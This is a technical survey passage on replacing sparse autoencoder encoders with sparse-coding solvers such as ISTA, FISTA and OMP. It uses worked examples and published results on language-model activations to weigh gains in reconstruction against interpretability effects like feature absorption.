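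This holds for every new code $z'$ if the step size $\eta$ is at most $1/L$, where $L$ is the largest eigenvalue of $D^\top D$. After adding the penalty and completing the square, each latent has its own small problem:

$$\min_{z'_i \ge 0} \; \frac{1}{2\eta}(z'_i - v_i)^2 + \lambda z'_i, \qquad v_i = z_i + \eta s_i.$$

The derivative is zero at $z'_i = v_i - \eta\lambda$. If that number is negative, the best allowed value is zero. The whole algorithm is therefore

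```
z = 0
repeat:
    r = x - D z
    z = max(0, z + η Dᵀ r - η λ)
```

Each iteration takes a gradient step on the code, subtracts $\eta\lambda$ from every latent and sets negative results to zero. The subtraction and cut-off together are called soft thresholding. Unlike JumpReLU, soft thresholding also reduces the latents that remain nonzero. In the signed version, each coefficient moves towards zero by $\eta\lambda$ and stops at zero if it would cross it.

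With $\eta \le 1/L$, the objective never rises from one step to the next. Large dictionaries require small steps because the eigenvalues of $D^\top D$ add up to the number of atoms, and at most $n$ of them are non-zero. For 16,384 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, $L$ is at least 7.1, so $\eta$ is at most 0.14. If $L$ is unknown, the solver can start with a larger step and shrink it until the inequality above holds, which Beck and Teboulle call backtracking. *A Field Guide to Forward-Backward Splitting* (2014), a review of the family of methods that includes ISTA, warns that performance depends heavily on implementation details such as the step size and the stopping rule.

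### How active atoms suppress overlapping ones

Because each atom has length one, the update for latent $i$ can also be written as

$$z_i \leftarrow \max\Big(0,\; (1-\eta)\,z_i + \eta\big(d_i^\top x - \sum_{j \ne i}(d_i^\top d_j)\,z_j - \lambda\big)\Big).$$

The sum is the interference that a one-step encoder can't remove. From the second step on, ISTA estimates it from the current code and subtracts it. At the first step the code is zero, so there is nothing to subtract and ISTA computes $\max(0,\, \eta D^\top x - \eta\lambda)$, which is a ReLU encoder that uses the atoms themselves as detectors.

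In the earlier example, two atoms have an inner product of 0.6 and the input is 10 times the first. The second atom is absent from the input but scores 6, so ISTA's first step may activate its latent. As the first latent grows towards $10 - \lambda$, it reduces the second atom's score towards $0.6\lambda$. This is below $\lambda$, so the second latent returns to zero.

The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) does the same in continuous time. Each latent has an internal state $u_i$, and its output is $z_i = \max(0,\, u_i - \lambda)$. The states follow the differential equation

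$$\tau\,\frac{du_i}{dt} = d_i^\top x - u_i - \sum_{j \ne i}(d_i^\top d_j)\,z_j,$$

where $\tau$ sets the speed. The input drives each state up in proportion to its atom's overlap with $x$, and every active latent inhibits the latents whose atoms overlap with its own. A latent below its threshold has zero output and inhibits nothing. When the states stop changing, each active atom's score equals $\lambda$ and no other atom's score exceeds it. These are exactly the conditions for a minimum of $F$, so LCA and ISTA settle on the same code.

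### FISTA's momentum

FISTA takes the same step from a different starting point. It first extends the previous move:

$$y = z^{(k)} + \frac{t_k - 1}{t_{k+1}}\big(z^{(k)} - z^{(k-1)}\big), \qquad t_{k+1} = \frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + 4t_k^2}}{2}, \qquad t_1 = 1.$$

FISTA applies the gradient step and the soft threshold to $y$, which is the current code plus a weighted copy of its previous move. The weight starts at zero and rises towards one, so the code moves further per iteration when successive steps point the same way. This adds negligible arithmetic to ISTA, but it lets the objective rise temporarily when the code overshoots.

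Let $z^{(0)}$ be the starting code, $z^*$ a minimiser and $F^*$ the minimum. Beck and Teboulle prove that after $k$ steps

$$F(z^{(k)}) - F^* \le \frac{\|z^{(0)} - z^*\|^2}{2\eta k} \;\;\text{(ISTA)}, \qquad F(z^{(k)}) - F^* \le \frac{2\,\|z^{(0)} - z^*\|^2}{\eta\,(k+1)^2} \;\;\text{(FISTA)}.$$

ISTA needs 100 times as many steps to make the bound 100 times smaller, while FISTA needs about ten times as many. When Beck and Teboulle used both to deblur a photograph, FISTA reached a lower objective in 100 steps than ISTA did in 1,000.

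These are worst-case rates for the whole run. Garrigos, Rosasco and Villa (2017), in *Thresholding gradient methods in Hilbert spaces*, prove that after finitely many steps ISTA's non-zero latents all lie in a fixed finite set containing the solution's support, and that ISTA converges linearly, meaning the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. *Local Linear Convergence of ISTA and FISTA on the LASSO Problem* (2015) gives similar bounds for both algorithms near the solution. However, the support can take many steps to settle.

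The three-atom example, in which $x = a + b$ and atom $c$ lies between $a$ and $b$, shows how slow this can be. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.35$, ISTA gives the following codes:

| Step | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.581 | 0.297 |
| 2 | 0.593 | 0.561 | 0.635 | 0.165 |
| 100 | 0.649 | 0.326 | 0.822 | 0.108 |
| 300 | 0.504 | 0.015 | 1.237 | 0.108 |
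| Limit | 0.478 | 0 | 1.278 | 0.105 |

By step 100 the objective is within 2.5% of its minimum, but the code still has three active latents instead of two. After that, ISTA mostly replaces $a$ and $b$ with $c$. Since $c = 0.35a + 0.75b$, this leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and only the penalty drives the replacement. Each unit of $c$ replaces a total of 1.1 units of $a$ and $b$, which lowers the L1 norm by only 0.1. ISTA takes 310 steps to set $b$ to zero, while FISTA first does so in fewer than 50.

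### What the penalty does to the code

At the minimum, every active atom still has a score of $\lambda$, whereas OMP's refit leaves its chosen atoms with scores of zero. The L1 solution therefore leaves part of each active atom's contribution in the residual. This shrinkage also affects SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. If an active atom overlaps with no other active atom, its coefficient shrinks by exactly $\lambda$. In the example, OMP finds $1.333c + 0.533a$ and ISTA finds $1.278c + 0.478a$.

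Barin-Pacela and colleagues compare FISTA with matching pursuit on an input $\alpha_1 d_1 + \alpha_2 d_2$, where the two atoms have a positive overlap $\rho$ and $\alpha_1$ is the larger coefficient. Matching pursuit picks $d_1$ first and overestimates its coefficient as $\alpha_1 + \rho\alpha_2$, then underestimates the coefficient of $d_2$ as $(1 - \rho^2)\alpha_2$. They write that FISTA converges to the correct coefficients because it adjusts both together, but this holds only in the limit of very small $\lambda$. If both atoms are active, the L1 solution is $\alpha_i - \lambda/(1 + \rho)$ for each, so FISTA removes the error due to selection order but biases both coefficients downward.

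A pursuit algorithm stops after $k$ atoms, but an L1 solver takes a penalty $\lambda$ instead, so a researcher can't set L0 directly. In the example, any $\lambda$ of 1.76 or more gives an empty code, values from 0.96 up to 1.76 give $c$ alone, and smaller values give $c$ and $a$. Reaching a chosen average L0, such as 40, means trying several values of $\lambda$. Even then, L0 varies between inputs, partly because doubling an activation has the same effect on the support as halving $\lambda$. The SAE's training penalty doesn't supply the right value either. Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran FISTA with $\lambda = 0.1$ on SAEs trained with a penalty of $10^{-4}$, then repeated the test with values from 0.001 to 2 to check that the mismatch had not caused their result.

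Stopping a run before it converges also makes L0 depend on the threshold for counting a latent as active. After 300 steps in the example, $b$ has a coefficient of 0.015, so L0 is 3 with a threshold of 0.01 and 2 with a threshold of 0.02.

O'Neill and colleagues trained a dictionary of 16,896 atoms on GPT-2 Small, using what they call LCA with 100 gradient-based steps per batch. No latent was exactly zero, so L0 was 16,896, but it fell to about 18.56 when they ignored values below $10^{-5}$. The thresholding step in ISTA and FISTA produces exact zeros, which plain gradient descent on an L1 penalty rarely does. An L0 from plain gradient descent therefore means little without its cut-off, and comparing it with the L0 of a TopK SAE requires particular care. On synthetic data, they plotted their results for several cut-offs and also against the L1 norm, which tiny values barely affect.

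### Thresholding, refitting and warm starts

The simplest way to deal with tiny values is to set to zero all values below a fixed cut-off, or all but the $k$ largest. Keeping the $k$ largest also lets the user control L0 directly. The reconstruction error then has to be recomputed from the new code, because otherwise the reported error and L0 would come from different codes.

Refitting removes the shrinkage by keeping the support that the L1 penalty selected and solving for its non-negative coefficients by least squares, without the penalty. In the example, this turns $1.278c + 0.478a$ into OMP's code.

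Thresholding and refitting work well together when the L1 solution is nearly right. With the tilted version of $c$, OMP limited to two atoms missed the only exact code, $a + b$. An L1 solver with $\lambda = 0.1$ returns $0.922a + 0.905b + 0.046c$. A cut-off of 0.1 removes $c$, and the refit gives exactly $a + b$. An L1 solver can correct an early mistake because it can lower any latent back to zero.

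But a refit can't repair a bad support. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tried it on the supports chosen by SAE encoders, using synthetic data with 5,000 features. The codes got worse, because most of the selected atoms were wrong.

The solver can save steps with a warm start, which means starting from the SAE encoder's code instead of from zero. This helps because both of Beck and Teboulle's bounds grow with the squared distance between the starting code and the solution. O'Neill and colleagues started ITO from SAE latents in some of their synthetic tests, and Evtimova and LeCun start FISTA from an encoder's output. The benefit can be small. In Barin-Pacela and colleagues' tests, a warm start gave TopK SAEs a modest advantage during the first ten steps and other SAEs almost none. After 100 steps, warm and cold starts had reached the same quality, as expected for a convex problem.

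### When the minimum is the wrong code

In the original example, with all three atoms in one plane, neither more steps nor a better starting point helps. The true code, $a + b$, and the wrong code, $1.333c + 0.533a$, both reconstruct the input exactly, but the true code has an L1 norm of 2 and the wrong code only 1.867. The L1 penalty is therefore lower for the wrong code, and a perfect solver with a small $\lambda$ returns $c$ and $a$. A larger $\lambda$ removes $a$ and leaves only $c$. Atom $b$ is absent from the solution at every value of $\lambda$.

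When ISTA starts from the true code with $\lambda = 0.1$, the code after 100 steps is $0.87a + 0.79b + 0.20c$, which is still close to the true one. After about 600 steps, $b$ has dropped out of the code. The objective falls at every step, even as the code moves away from the one that generated the input.

Greedy selection and the L1 penalty can fail on different inputs. For the input $3a + b$, OMP finds the right code, but the L1 solution is still wrong. The true code has an L1 norm of 4, while $2.533a + 1.333c$ also reconstructs the input exactly and has an L1 norm of 3.867. Replacing $b$ with $c$ reduces the L1 norm by the same amount however large the coefficient of $a$ is.

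A stronger solver can improve on an encoder's code until it reaches the minimum of the objective. The dictionary and the penalty, not the solver, determine whether the code at that minimum recovers the atoms that produced the activation.

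## How much does reconstruction improve when only the encoder is replaced?

In tests on language models, replacing a trained SAE's encoder with a pursuit algorithm has generally improved reconstruction at the same L0, but the gains have varied widely. OMP reduced the error by about a fifth for an ordinary TopK SAE on a small model. The gains were large for SAEs with unusually restricted dictionaries and close to zero for SAEs with few atoms.

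### The first experiments

Lewis Smith introduced ITO for SAEs in a Google DeepMind post in April 2024. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) describes this as the first use of gradient pursuit on a trained SAE's decoder.

Smith's main experiment used a single-layer language model. The team had trained several SAEs on its neuron activations with different L1 penalties, so each SAE had a different L0. Smith discarded the encoders and ran non-negative gradient pursuit over each dictionary. Gradient pursuit adds at most one atom per step, so the number of steps sets the target L0, and varying it gives a whole sparsity-reconstruction frontier from a single dictionary. Smith measured the loss recovered at each target L0.

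Training fixes an encoder's L0, so the encoder frontier Smith used for comparison joins points from different SAEs, each with its own dictionary. ITO generally recovered significantly more of the loss than the encoders did at the same L0. The team saw similar results at other places in the network and in larger models.

Smith also ran gradient pursuit over a random dictionary of the same size, and it performed very poorly. A strong solver therefore can't get good reconstructions from any large set of directions, at least at low L0. A rough calculation shows that in 2,304 dimensions, the 20 best-aligned of 16,384 random atoms account for only about a tenth of an activation's squared length, because nearly all random atoms are close to perpendicular to it.

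Trained directions seem to matter less in some other settings. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that TopK SAEs with frozen decoders remained competitive with fully trained ones on Gemma-2-2B. This result probably differs from Smith's because these SAEs used 160 latents per input, on a different model and with other measures of quality. Better encoders can't explain the difference, because no encoder can reconstruct an activation better than the best code over the same dictionary.

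Smith presented the gains from ITO as curves, without numerical values. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues plot encoder frontiers for neuron activations in the one-layer model GELU-1L in the published version of their Gated SAE paper, *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Judging by the plot's axis, the encoders recover between 88% and 100% of the loss at L0 values up to about 100, so a replacement encoder could add at most 12 percentage points there. A few points can still matter, because even mediocre reconstructions score highly on this measure.

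### A smaller gap for Gated SAEs

Smith repeated the experiment for an appendix to the Gated SAE paper. Rajamanoharan and colleagues plot the encoder frontiers of Gated and baseline SAEs next to the ITO frontier of the best dictionary of each type. The gap between the encoder and ITO frontiers is much smaller for Gated SAEs than for baseline SAEs.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues consider gradient pursuit strong enough to be a practical upper limit on encoder performance. Gated encoders are already fairly close to that limit.

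When gradient pursuit replaced both encoders, the best Gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best baseline dictionary. Gated SAEs had a much clearer lead when each SAE used its own encoder. This suggests that much of their advantage comes from better encoding, although Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found that the Gated dictionaries had a small but real advantage at most target L0s.

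Shrinkage might explain why baseline SAEs gain more from ITO than Gated SAEs do, because baseline SAEs suffer from it and Gated SAEs, which apply the L1 penalty only to detection, don't. To test this, the team froze the encoder and decoder directions of baseline SAEs and trained only a scale and an offset for each latent. This corrected the shrinkage but raised the loss recovered only a little, leaving a significant gap to the Gated SAEs. Shrinkage therefore explains only part of the difference in gains from ITO.

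### Better coefficients or better atoms?

A new solver can improve a code by giving the same atoms better coefficients or by choosing different atoms. Refitting the encoder's own support separates the two effects. Let $E$ be the reconstruction error of each code:

$$E_{\text{encoder}} - E_{\text{ITO}} = \underbrace{(E_{\text{encoder}} - E_{\text{refit}})}_{\text{better coefficients}} + \underbrace{(E_{\text{refit}} - E_{\text{ITO}})}_{\text{different atoms}}.$$

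An exact non-negative refit can't increase the error, so the coefficient term is never negative. The other term can be negative if a greedy solver chooses worse atoms than the encoder did.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an experiment that optimised only the activations, keeping the decoder and each input's active latents fixed. This noticeably improved both the squared error and the language model's next-token loss for ReLU and TopK SAEs. In ReLU SAEs the activations rose on average, as expected if the L1 penalty had shrunk them. In TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty, they changed less and in no consistent direction.

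*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats this test and finds the same pattern. Refitting improved TopK codes somewhat even though the average activation stayed the same, so some latents must have been too strong and others too weak. These errors depend on which other atoms are active, so a fixed scale and offset for each latent can't correct them. A least-squares refit can correct them because it solves for all of an input's coefficients together.

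The choice of atoms matters too. One reader of Smith's post suspected that gradient pursuit mostly kept the encoder's choices and gained its advantage from small adjustments to weak latents. Smith replied that the team had tried two simpler repairs. One kept the encoder's top $k$ latents and optimised their coefficients for each input, and the other learned a scale correction for shrinkage. Gradient pursuit consistently did better than both, so some of its gain must have come from choosing different atoms. Smith gave no figures for this comparison either, and a lower error doesn't establish that the new atoms are easier to interpret.

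### Using one solver to compare dictionaries

Smith's main purpose was to compare dictionaries. When each SAE uses its own encoder, an SAE with an L0 of 99 will usually recover more of the loss than one with an L0 of 20 because it uses more latents, so the comparison can't show which dictionary is better. Running the same solver on both dictionaries, with 20 atoms per input, removes the differences in L0 and encoder.

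The dictionary from the SAE with an L0 of 99 had the best frontier, even at much lower target L0s. At a target of 20, it outperformed the dictionary trained at an L0 of 20. The Gated SAE paper reports the same pattern for baseline SAEs. When gradient pursuit could use only 10 atoms, dictionaries trained at an L0 of around 100 outperformed those trained at around 10.

Google DeepMind checked this without gradient pursuit by keeping the original encoders and setting all but the $k$ largest latents to zero. This supported the same conclusion, so the result isn't specific to the solver. Smith suggested that researchers might train SAEs at a higher L0 than seems best for interpretability and reduce it afterwards, either with ITO or by keeping only the top $k$ latents.

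These results are harder to interpret because baseline SAEs often give many latents tiny activations, which count towards L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction. Gradient pursuit rarely does this, because the atoms it selects usually receive substantial coefficients. If an encoder activates 40 latents and 15 of them are negligible, a comparison with gradient pursuit at 40 atoms is really against an encoder that effectively uses 25. Part of gradient pursuit's advantage would disappear if the negligible latents were deleted and both methods were compared at an L0 of 25.

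The comparison between dictionaries doesn't have this problem at test time, since the solver limits both to the same number of atoms. But the training L0 may be misleading. If most of an SAE's 99 active latents fire only weakly, its dictionary was effectively trained with a much sparser code. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention this as a possible explanation for the whole effect. The top-$k$ check doesn't rule it out, because it changes only how many latents are used at test time, not how many mattered during training.

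Another possible explanation is that the L1 penalty distorts the dictionary's directions, since a baseline SAE needs a strong penalty to reach a low L0. The Gated SAE results fit this explanation, because the best Gated dictionary had a training L0 of only about 20 to 30, and Gated SAEs often did best when the target was close to their training L0. But the results fit the other explanation equally well, because Gated SAEs also cut off faint activations, which makes their L0 a more accurate count. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require dictionaries trained without an L1 penalty and with an exact limit on active latents, such as TopK dictionaries with different values of $k$.

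Later work also found that the training L0 matters: *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), which studies BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, argues that training with an incorrect L0 leads to incorrect features. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) trains a single SAE to work at many sparsity levels, up to 128 active latents. In tests on Gemma-2-2B with 65,536 atoms, this SAE matched or beat separately trained JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs at every sparsity level. It achieves much of what Smith hoped to get from ITO, a single dictionary that works at any L0, while keeping a one-step encoder.

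Comparing dictionaries with the same solver can still favour one of them. Greedy algorithms have more trouble with overlapping atoms, so if two dictionaries allow equally good codes, the one with less overlap may score higher. A larger dictionary also has an advantage at equal L0 because the solver has more atoms to choose from.

### OMP on frozen dictionaries in 2026

Mendoza-Smith provides the numbers that the early experiments lack. The paper mainly studies the Expander SAE, a TopK SAE in which each atom has only $d$ non-zero entries, at positions chosen randomly before training. A small $d$ saves storage. For Qwen2.5-3B, atoms with 7 non-zero entries out of 2,048 need 293 times fewer learned decoder values than ordinary atoms. The encoder is tied, meaning it uses the atoms themselves as detectors.

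Mendoza-Smith froze the trained dictionaries and replaced the encoders with OMP, allowing 64 atoms per input. The table gives the loss recovered at layer 12 of two language models, averaged over three training runs.

| Dictionary | Qwen2.5-3B, encoder | Qwen2.5-3B, OMP | Llama-3.2-1B, encoder | Llama-3.2-1B, OMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expander, $d = 7$ | 0.828 | 0.901 | 0.608 | 0.726 |
| Expander, $d = 30$ | 0.894 | 0.914 | 0.707 | 0.765 |
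| Expander, $d = 102$ | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.758 | 0.798 |
| Dense, 240 atoms | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.767 | 0.772 |
| Dense, 816 atoms | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.873 | 0.880 |

The gains were largest for the most compressed dictionaries, at 0.073 on Qwen and 0.118 on Llama. For these dictionaries, OMP recovered 42% (Qwen) and 30% (Llama) of the loss that the encoder had not, compared with 17% to 20% for the other Expander dictionaries.

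The dense dictionaries gained only 0.003 to 0.007, but this doesn't show that a full-sized dense SAE would gain equally little. Mendoza-Smith gave them as many learned decoder values as the Expander SAEs with $d = 30$ and $d = 102$, so they had only 240 or 816 atoms. That is fewer than the 2,048 dimensions of the activations, so the atoms don't have to overlap, and OMP may have had little interference to remove. The dense SAEs also have separate encoder weights, which can adapt to overlaps in a way that a tied encoder can't.

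A better solver also didn't make up for a restricted dictionary. With their ordinary encoders, dense SAEs with the full 16,384 atoms recovered 0.983 of the loss on Qwen and 0.958 on Llama. The most compressed Expander dictionaries stayed well below those figures even with OMP.

Mendoza-Smith used OMP to compare dictionaries, as Smith had used gradient pursuit. When each SAE used its own encoder, the dense SAE with 240 atoms beat the Expander SAE with $d = 30$ by 0.060 on Llama and 0.012 on Qwen. With OMP, the dense dictionary's lead on Llama shrank to 0.007, and the Expander dictionary led by 0.005 on Qwen. Using the encoders to compare the dictionaries would therefore have ranked them wrongly on Qwen, though the final difference is tiny. The dense SAE with 816 atoms still beat the Expander SAE with $d = 102$ on both models when OMP replaced the encoders.

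### An ordinary TopK SAE

The best evidence about an ordinary SAE comes from Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. Mendoza-Smith trained a dense TopK SAE with 4,096 atoms on the model's 512-dimensional activations. With 64 active latents, the encoder's average relative error (the residual's length divided by the activation's length) was 0.343, and OMP reduced it to 0.270. Squaring these averages gives a rough estimate of the unexplained share of the activations' squared length, which fell from about 12% to 7%.

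This result avoids two problems with the early experiments. The SAE had no L1 penalty, so OMP had no penalty-induced shrinkage to correct. The encoder and OMP were also both limited to 64 atoms, so faint activations could not inflate the encoder's L0.

Mendoza-Smith's algorithm as published refits by ordinary least squares and so allows negative coefficients, which may exaggerate the gain. Smith's gradient pursuit did not allow them. Mendoza-Smith also trained the SAE on only 200,000 tokens, while Rajamanoharan and colleagues used hundreds of millions to billions of activations. An encoder with more training might leave less room for improvement. Mendoza-Smith does not report loss recovered for OMP on this SAE, so the effect of the lower error on the language model is unknown.

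On the Expander dictionaries for Pythia-70M, OMP reduced the error by 15% to 25% at every tested combination of $d$ and L0. The measured gap depends on the solver even when the dictionary is fixed, since two other classical solvers, NIHT and CoSaMP, recovered only part of OMP's gain. NIHT takes a gradient step on the whole code and keeps the largest $k$ entries, while CoSaMP repeatedly adds a group of atoms, refits and discards the weakest. Mendoza-Smith suggests that choosing one atom at a time, as OMP does, is more robust when activations are not exact sums of $k$ atoms.

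Another experiment varied how many atoms the solver chose before recalculating the residual. Every run used the Expander dictionary with $d = 7$ and ended with 64 atoms.

| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Trained encoder | 0.570 |
| All 64 atoms at once, then a refit | 0.546 |
| 16 atoms at a time | 0.489 |
| 4 atoms at a time | 0.465 |
| 1 atom at a time (OMP) | 0.458 |

Choosing all 64 atoms at once is similar to what the encoder does, and the two supports overlap by about 82%, so the improvement of 0.024 comes mainly from better coefficients. This is about a fifth of the total improvement of 0.112. The rest comes from recalculating the residual between choices, which lets the solver avoid atoms that only duplicate earlier ones. This agrees with Smith's report that refitting the encoder's choices is not enough, and quantifies it, although for an unusual kind of SAE. Recalculating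 the residual only after every fourth atom still achieves 94% of OMP's improvement.

### JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs

Researchers now mostly use JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs, which *Sparse but Wrong* describes as the state of the art. As of December 2026, no published study appears to report the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction on a language model when a pursuit algorithm or an L1 solver replaces the encoder in these SAEs.

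The closest experiment is by Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*. They used public SAEs for Gemma and Llama models, including the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Vafaii and colleagues identify as JumpReLU SAEs. For each input, they kept the encoder's active latents and refitted the coefficients by non-negative least squares, without letting a solver choose new atoms. They required the refitted codes to have no more error than the originals, but they studied how the codes behave in interventions, not how much the error fell.

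In those interventions, Zhang and colleagues transferred the values of a small group of latents from one sentence to a similar sentence with a different grammatical subject, and checked whether the model's preference switched, for example from "is" to "are". The refitted codes had slightly different effects from the encoder's codes, by an amount that depended on how the researchers equalised the strength of the interventions. On 304 new inputs for a Llama model, the average difference in the model's relative preference for the two answers was 0.181 logits when they matched the overall size of the change to the activations, and 0.021 logits when they matched the size of the change in the model's output. On this task, the refit therefore affected the strength of the intervention more than its result.

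The reduced gap for Gated SAEs suggests that ITO would improve JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs less than it improved the ReLU SAEs of 2024. The Gated SAEs of Rajamanoharan and colleagues share weights, so their encoder is equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder. BatchTopK SAEs also become JumpReLU SAEs after training, when a fixed threshold replaces the limit on active latents across the batch. But this evidence is indirect because these SAEs have different training objectives, which affect both the detectors and the dictionary, so the form of the encoder alone isn't enough to predict the size of the gain.

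## Are the codes from a replaced encoder more or less interpretable?

Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better explanation, and few experiments have compared the interpretability of codes from the original encoder and its replacement over the same dictionary. The main ones are a brief comparison by Google DeepMind in 2024, which found no obvious difference, and a larger set of tests in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* (Sun, Wang and Hu, 2026), which found improvements on some measures and losses on others.

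### Strong and weak activations

Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind inspected a few latents by hand and found their activations about equally interpretable with gradient pursuit and with the original encoder. Smith then plotted one latent's activations under both methods, choosing it arbitrarily except for checking that it was interpretable. The latent came from an SAE with an L0 of about 40, so Smith set gradient pursuit's target L0 to 40.

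The two methods gave highly correlated values when the latent was strongly active, but barely correlated values when it was weakly active. The plot also shows that gradient pursuit tends to avoid faint activations. The methods often chose different latents for the same input, especially among the weakly active ones.

Agreement on strong activations is expected, because an atom that accounts for much of an activation scores highly despite some interference, so both methods should find it. Existing labels based on latents' strongest activations should therefore mostly remain valid after the encoder is replaced. But tests that use only the strongest activations can't show how the methods differ. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, had a language model describe each latent from its ten most strongly activating tokens, and they recommend sampling from the whole range of activations in future.

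The disagreement on weak activations is harder to interpret. The encoder may be wrong, because interference from strong atoms can outweigh the signal from a weak one. Gradient pursuit removes most of that interference.

Gradient pursuit may also be wrong about which concepts are present. It chooses its last atoms to fit a small residual, which contains noise and the errors of earlier choices as well as any weak concepts. Some atom will always partly fit this residual, even if it is purely random. In 2,304 dimensions, the projection of a random residual onto the best of 16,384 well-spread atoms would typically be about 8% of the residual's length. This helps explain why gradient pursuit produces few faint activations, and means that a clearly non-zero coefficient is weak evidence that the concept is present.

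The two methods also used different numbers of atoms on individual inputs, because the encoder's L0 of 40 was an average, while gradient pursuit took about 40 atoms every time. On a simple input, gradient pursuit had to add atoms that the encoder would leave out, and on a complicated one it had to stop early.

Part of the difference in correlation may be statistical. Suppose both methods measure a latent's true strength with independent errors of standard deviation 1. If the true strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 20, the two measurements have a correlation of 0.97. Among inputs with a true strength below 2, the correlation is only 0.25, although the errors are the same size. Smith was unsure whether weak activations are mostly noise or whether the two methods detect weak features differently.

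One latent from one SAE can't settle this. A better comparison would use many randomly chosen latents, sample weak activations as well as strong ones, and hide from the raters which method produced each example. Smith did not recommend gradient pursuit as a drop-in replacement without a more detailed study of this kind.

### Does a shared encoder cause the faults of SAEs?

Sun and colleagues make a stronger claim. They attribute four common faults of SAEs to amortised inference:

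- Dead latents almost never activate.
- Dense latents activate on a large share of tokens, so it is hard to connect them with any one concept.
- Feature splitting divides one concept among several similar latents.
- Feature absorption makes a general latent fail to fire because a more specific latent has taken over part of its direction.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a latent that seems to track words starting with S but fails to fire on "short", because a latent for "short" already includes the "starts with S" direction. The SAE uses one fewer active latent this way, but the general latent becomes an unreliable classifier.

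According to Sun and colleagues, these faults are linked because one encoder has to handle every input. Some concepts are more common than others, and some inputs need more latents, but training adjusts a single set of weights to reduce the average loss. The encoder therefore works less well for some inputs. When Sun and colleagues tracked SAEs through training, higher sparsity usually made several of the faults worse.

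Papernotes' *The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, an online summary of the paper, describes an extreme case in which a standard SAE with high sparsity had 35% dead latents and a 92% absorption rate late in training. TopK SAEs had fewer dense latents, but splitting and absorption still increased with training and sparsity.

The average amortisation gap shrank during training even as the faults got worse. Sun and colleagues take this to show that a better average objective does not guarantee more interpretable latents. But it is also hard to reconcile with their explanation, because faults caused by the encoder's failure to find optimal codes should have become less common as its codes approached the optimum. *A is for Absorption* offers a different explanation, at least for absorption: some concepts always occur with a more general one, and an SAE can make its codes sparser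 by merging the two.

### Changing the inference and keeping the decoder

To test their explanation, Sun and colleagues compared three ways of computing codes with the same decoder. Fully amortised inference uses the encoder alone. Semi-amortised inference starts from the encoder's code and improves it with a few steps of ISTA. Non-amortised inference solves for each input's code from scratch. They adjusted the L1 penalty to make the codes similarly sparse, because a difference in sparsity might otherwise explain the results.

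The table shows some of the results that Papernotes lists. Normalised error is the squared reconstruction error relative to the size of the activations. The splitting score is the gain in F1 when a classifier for a known concept can use two latents instead of one. Lower is better in every column.

| SAE | Inference | Normalised error | Dead latents | Splitting score | Absorption rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
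| TopK, Pythia-160M | Encoder | 1.499 | 30.7% | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| TopK, Pythia-160M | Encoder, then ISTA | 0.087 | 2.2% | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| JumpReLU, Gemma-2-2B | Encoder | 0.341 | 10.2% | 0.032 | 0.923 |
| JumpReLU, Gemma-2-2B | Encoder, then ISTA | 0.236 | 8.6% | 0.001 | 0.000 |

ISTA improved every measure in the table, but the TopK encoder was a poor baseline. Under the usual definitions of normalised error, an SAE with a constant output could score 1, and the TopK SAE scored 1.499. The gains may come from replacing an encoder that worked badly, in which case replacing a good one would help much less. The JumpReLU encoder had a more normal error, but its absorption rate fell from 0.923 to exactly zero with ISTA. Such a large change may reflect how the measure responds to a different pattern of activations, as well as any real improvement in the latents.

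Having fewer dead latents does not necessarily make the codes more interpretable. If a latent never fires during training, its atom gets no gradient from the ordinary reconstruction loss and may have learned little from the data, unless the training method revives it. A solver that uses such an atom may add an almost arbitrary direction to the explanation.

Running more ISTA steps also did not keep reducing absorption. Papernotes reports that, for a BatchTopK SAE, increasing the steps from 5 to 50 cut the normalised error from 0.477 to 0.046 but slightly raised the absorption rate, from 0.110 to 0.121.

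Vafaii and colleagues, who review these experiments, note other results against the general claim. Extra ISTA steps barely changed the probing scores of BatchTopK SAEs. Solving from scratch worsened splitting for TopK SAEs on Gemma and increased the number of dead latents in standard SAEs on Pythia. The extra dead latents might not be a fault, because a solver that explains away overlapping atoms could stop using near-duplicates, but they contradict the idea that less amortisation always means fewer dead latents.

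Vafaii and colleagues report more favourable results for Pythia-160M in an appendix. Semi-amortised and non-amortised inference both made targeted probing more selective and generally improved the scores for interventions on generated text. Targeted probing tests whether a group of latents affects one concept without affecting others. In a version introduced by Karvonen and colleagues, researchers train a classifier for each of several concepts, switch off the latents most relevant to one concept, and check whether only that concept's classifier gets worse.

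These tests are closer than dead-latent counts to how researchers use SAEs, and they suggest that better inference can make an existing dictionary more useful. However, they cover one small model, and larger coefficients might explain some of the gain, because switching off a latent with a larger coefficient changes the activation more. A fair comparison has to match the strength of the interventions.

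### Why a better solver may leave absorption in place

Absorption can be part of the dictionary itself, and then a better solver will reproduce it. Let $g$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $s$ a perpendicular direction for everything else about the word "short", both of length one. The activation for "short" is $g + s$. Suppose the dictionary contains $g$ and an absorbing atom

$$h = \frac{g + s}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

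On "short", $h$ scores 1.414 and $g$ scores 1, so matching pursuit picks $h$. This reconstructs the activation exactly, so $g$ stays inactive even though the word starts with S. The L1 solution also leaves $g$ at zero. The fault is therefore present in the sparsest code, which both methods find.

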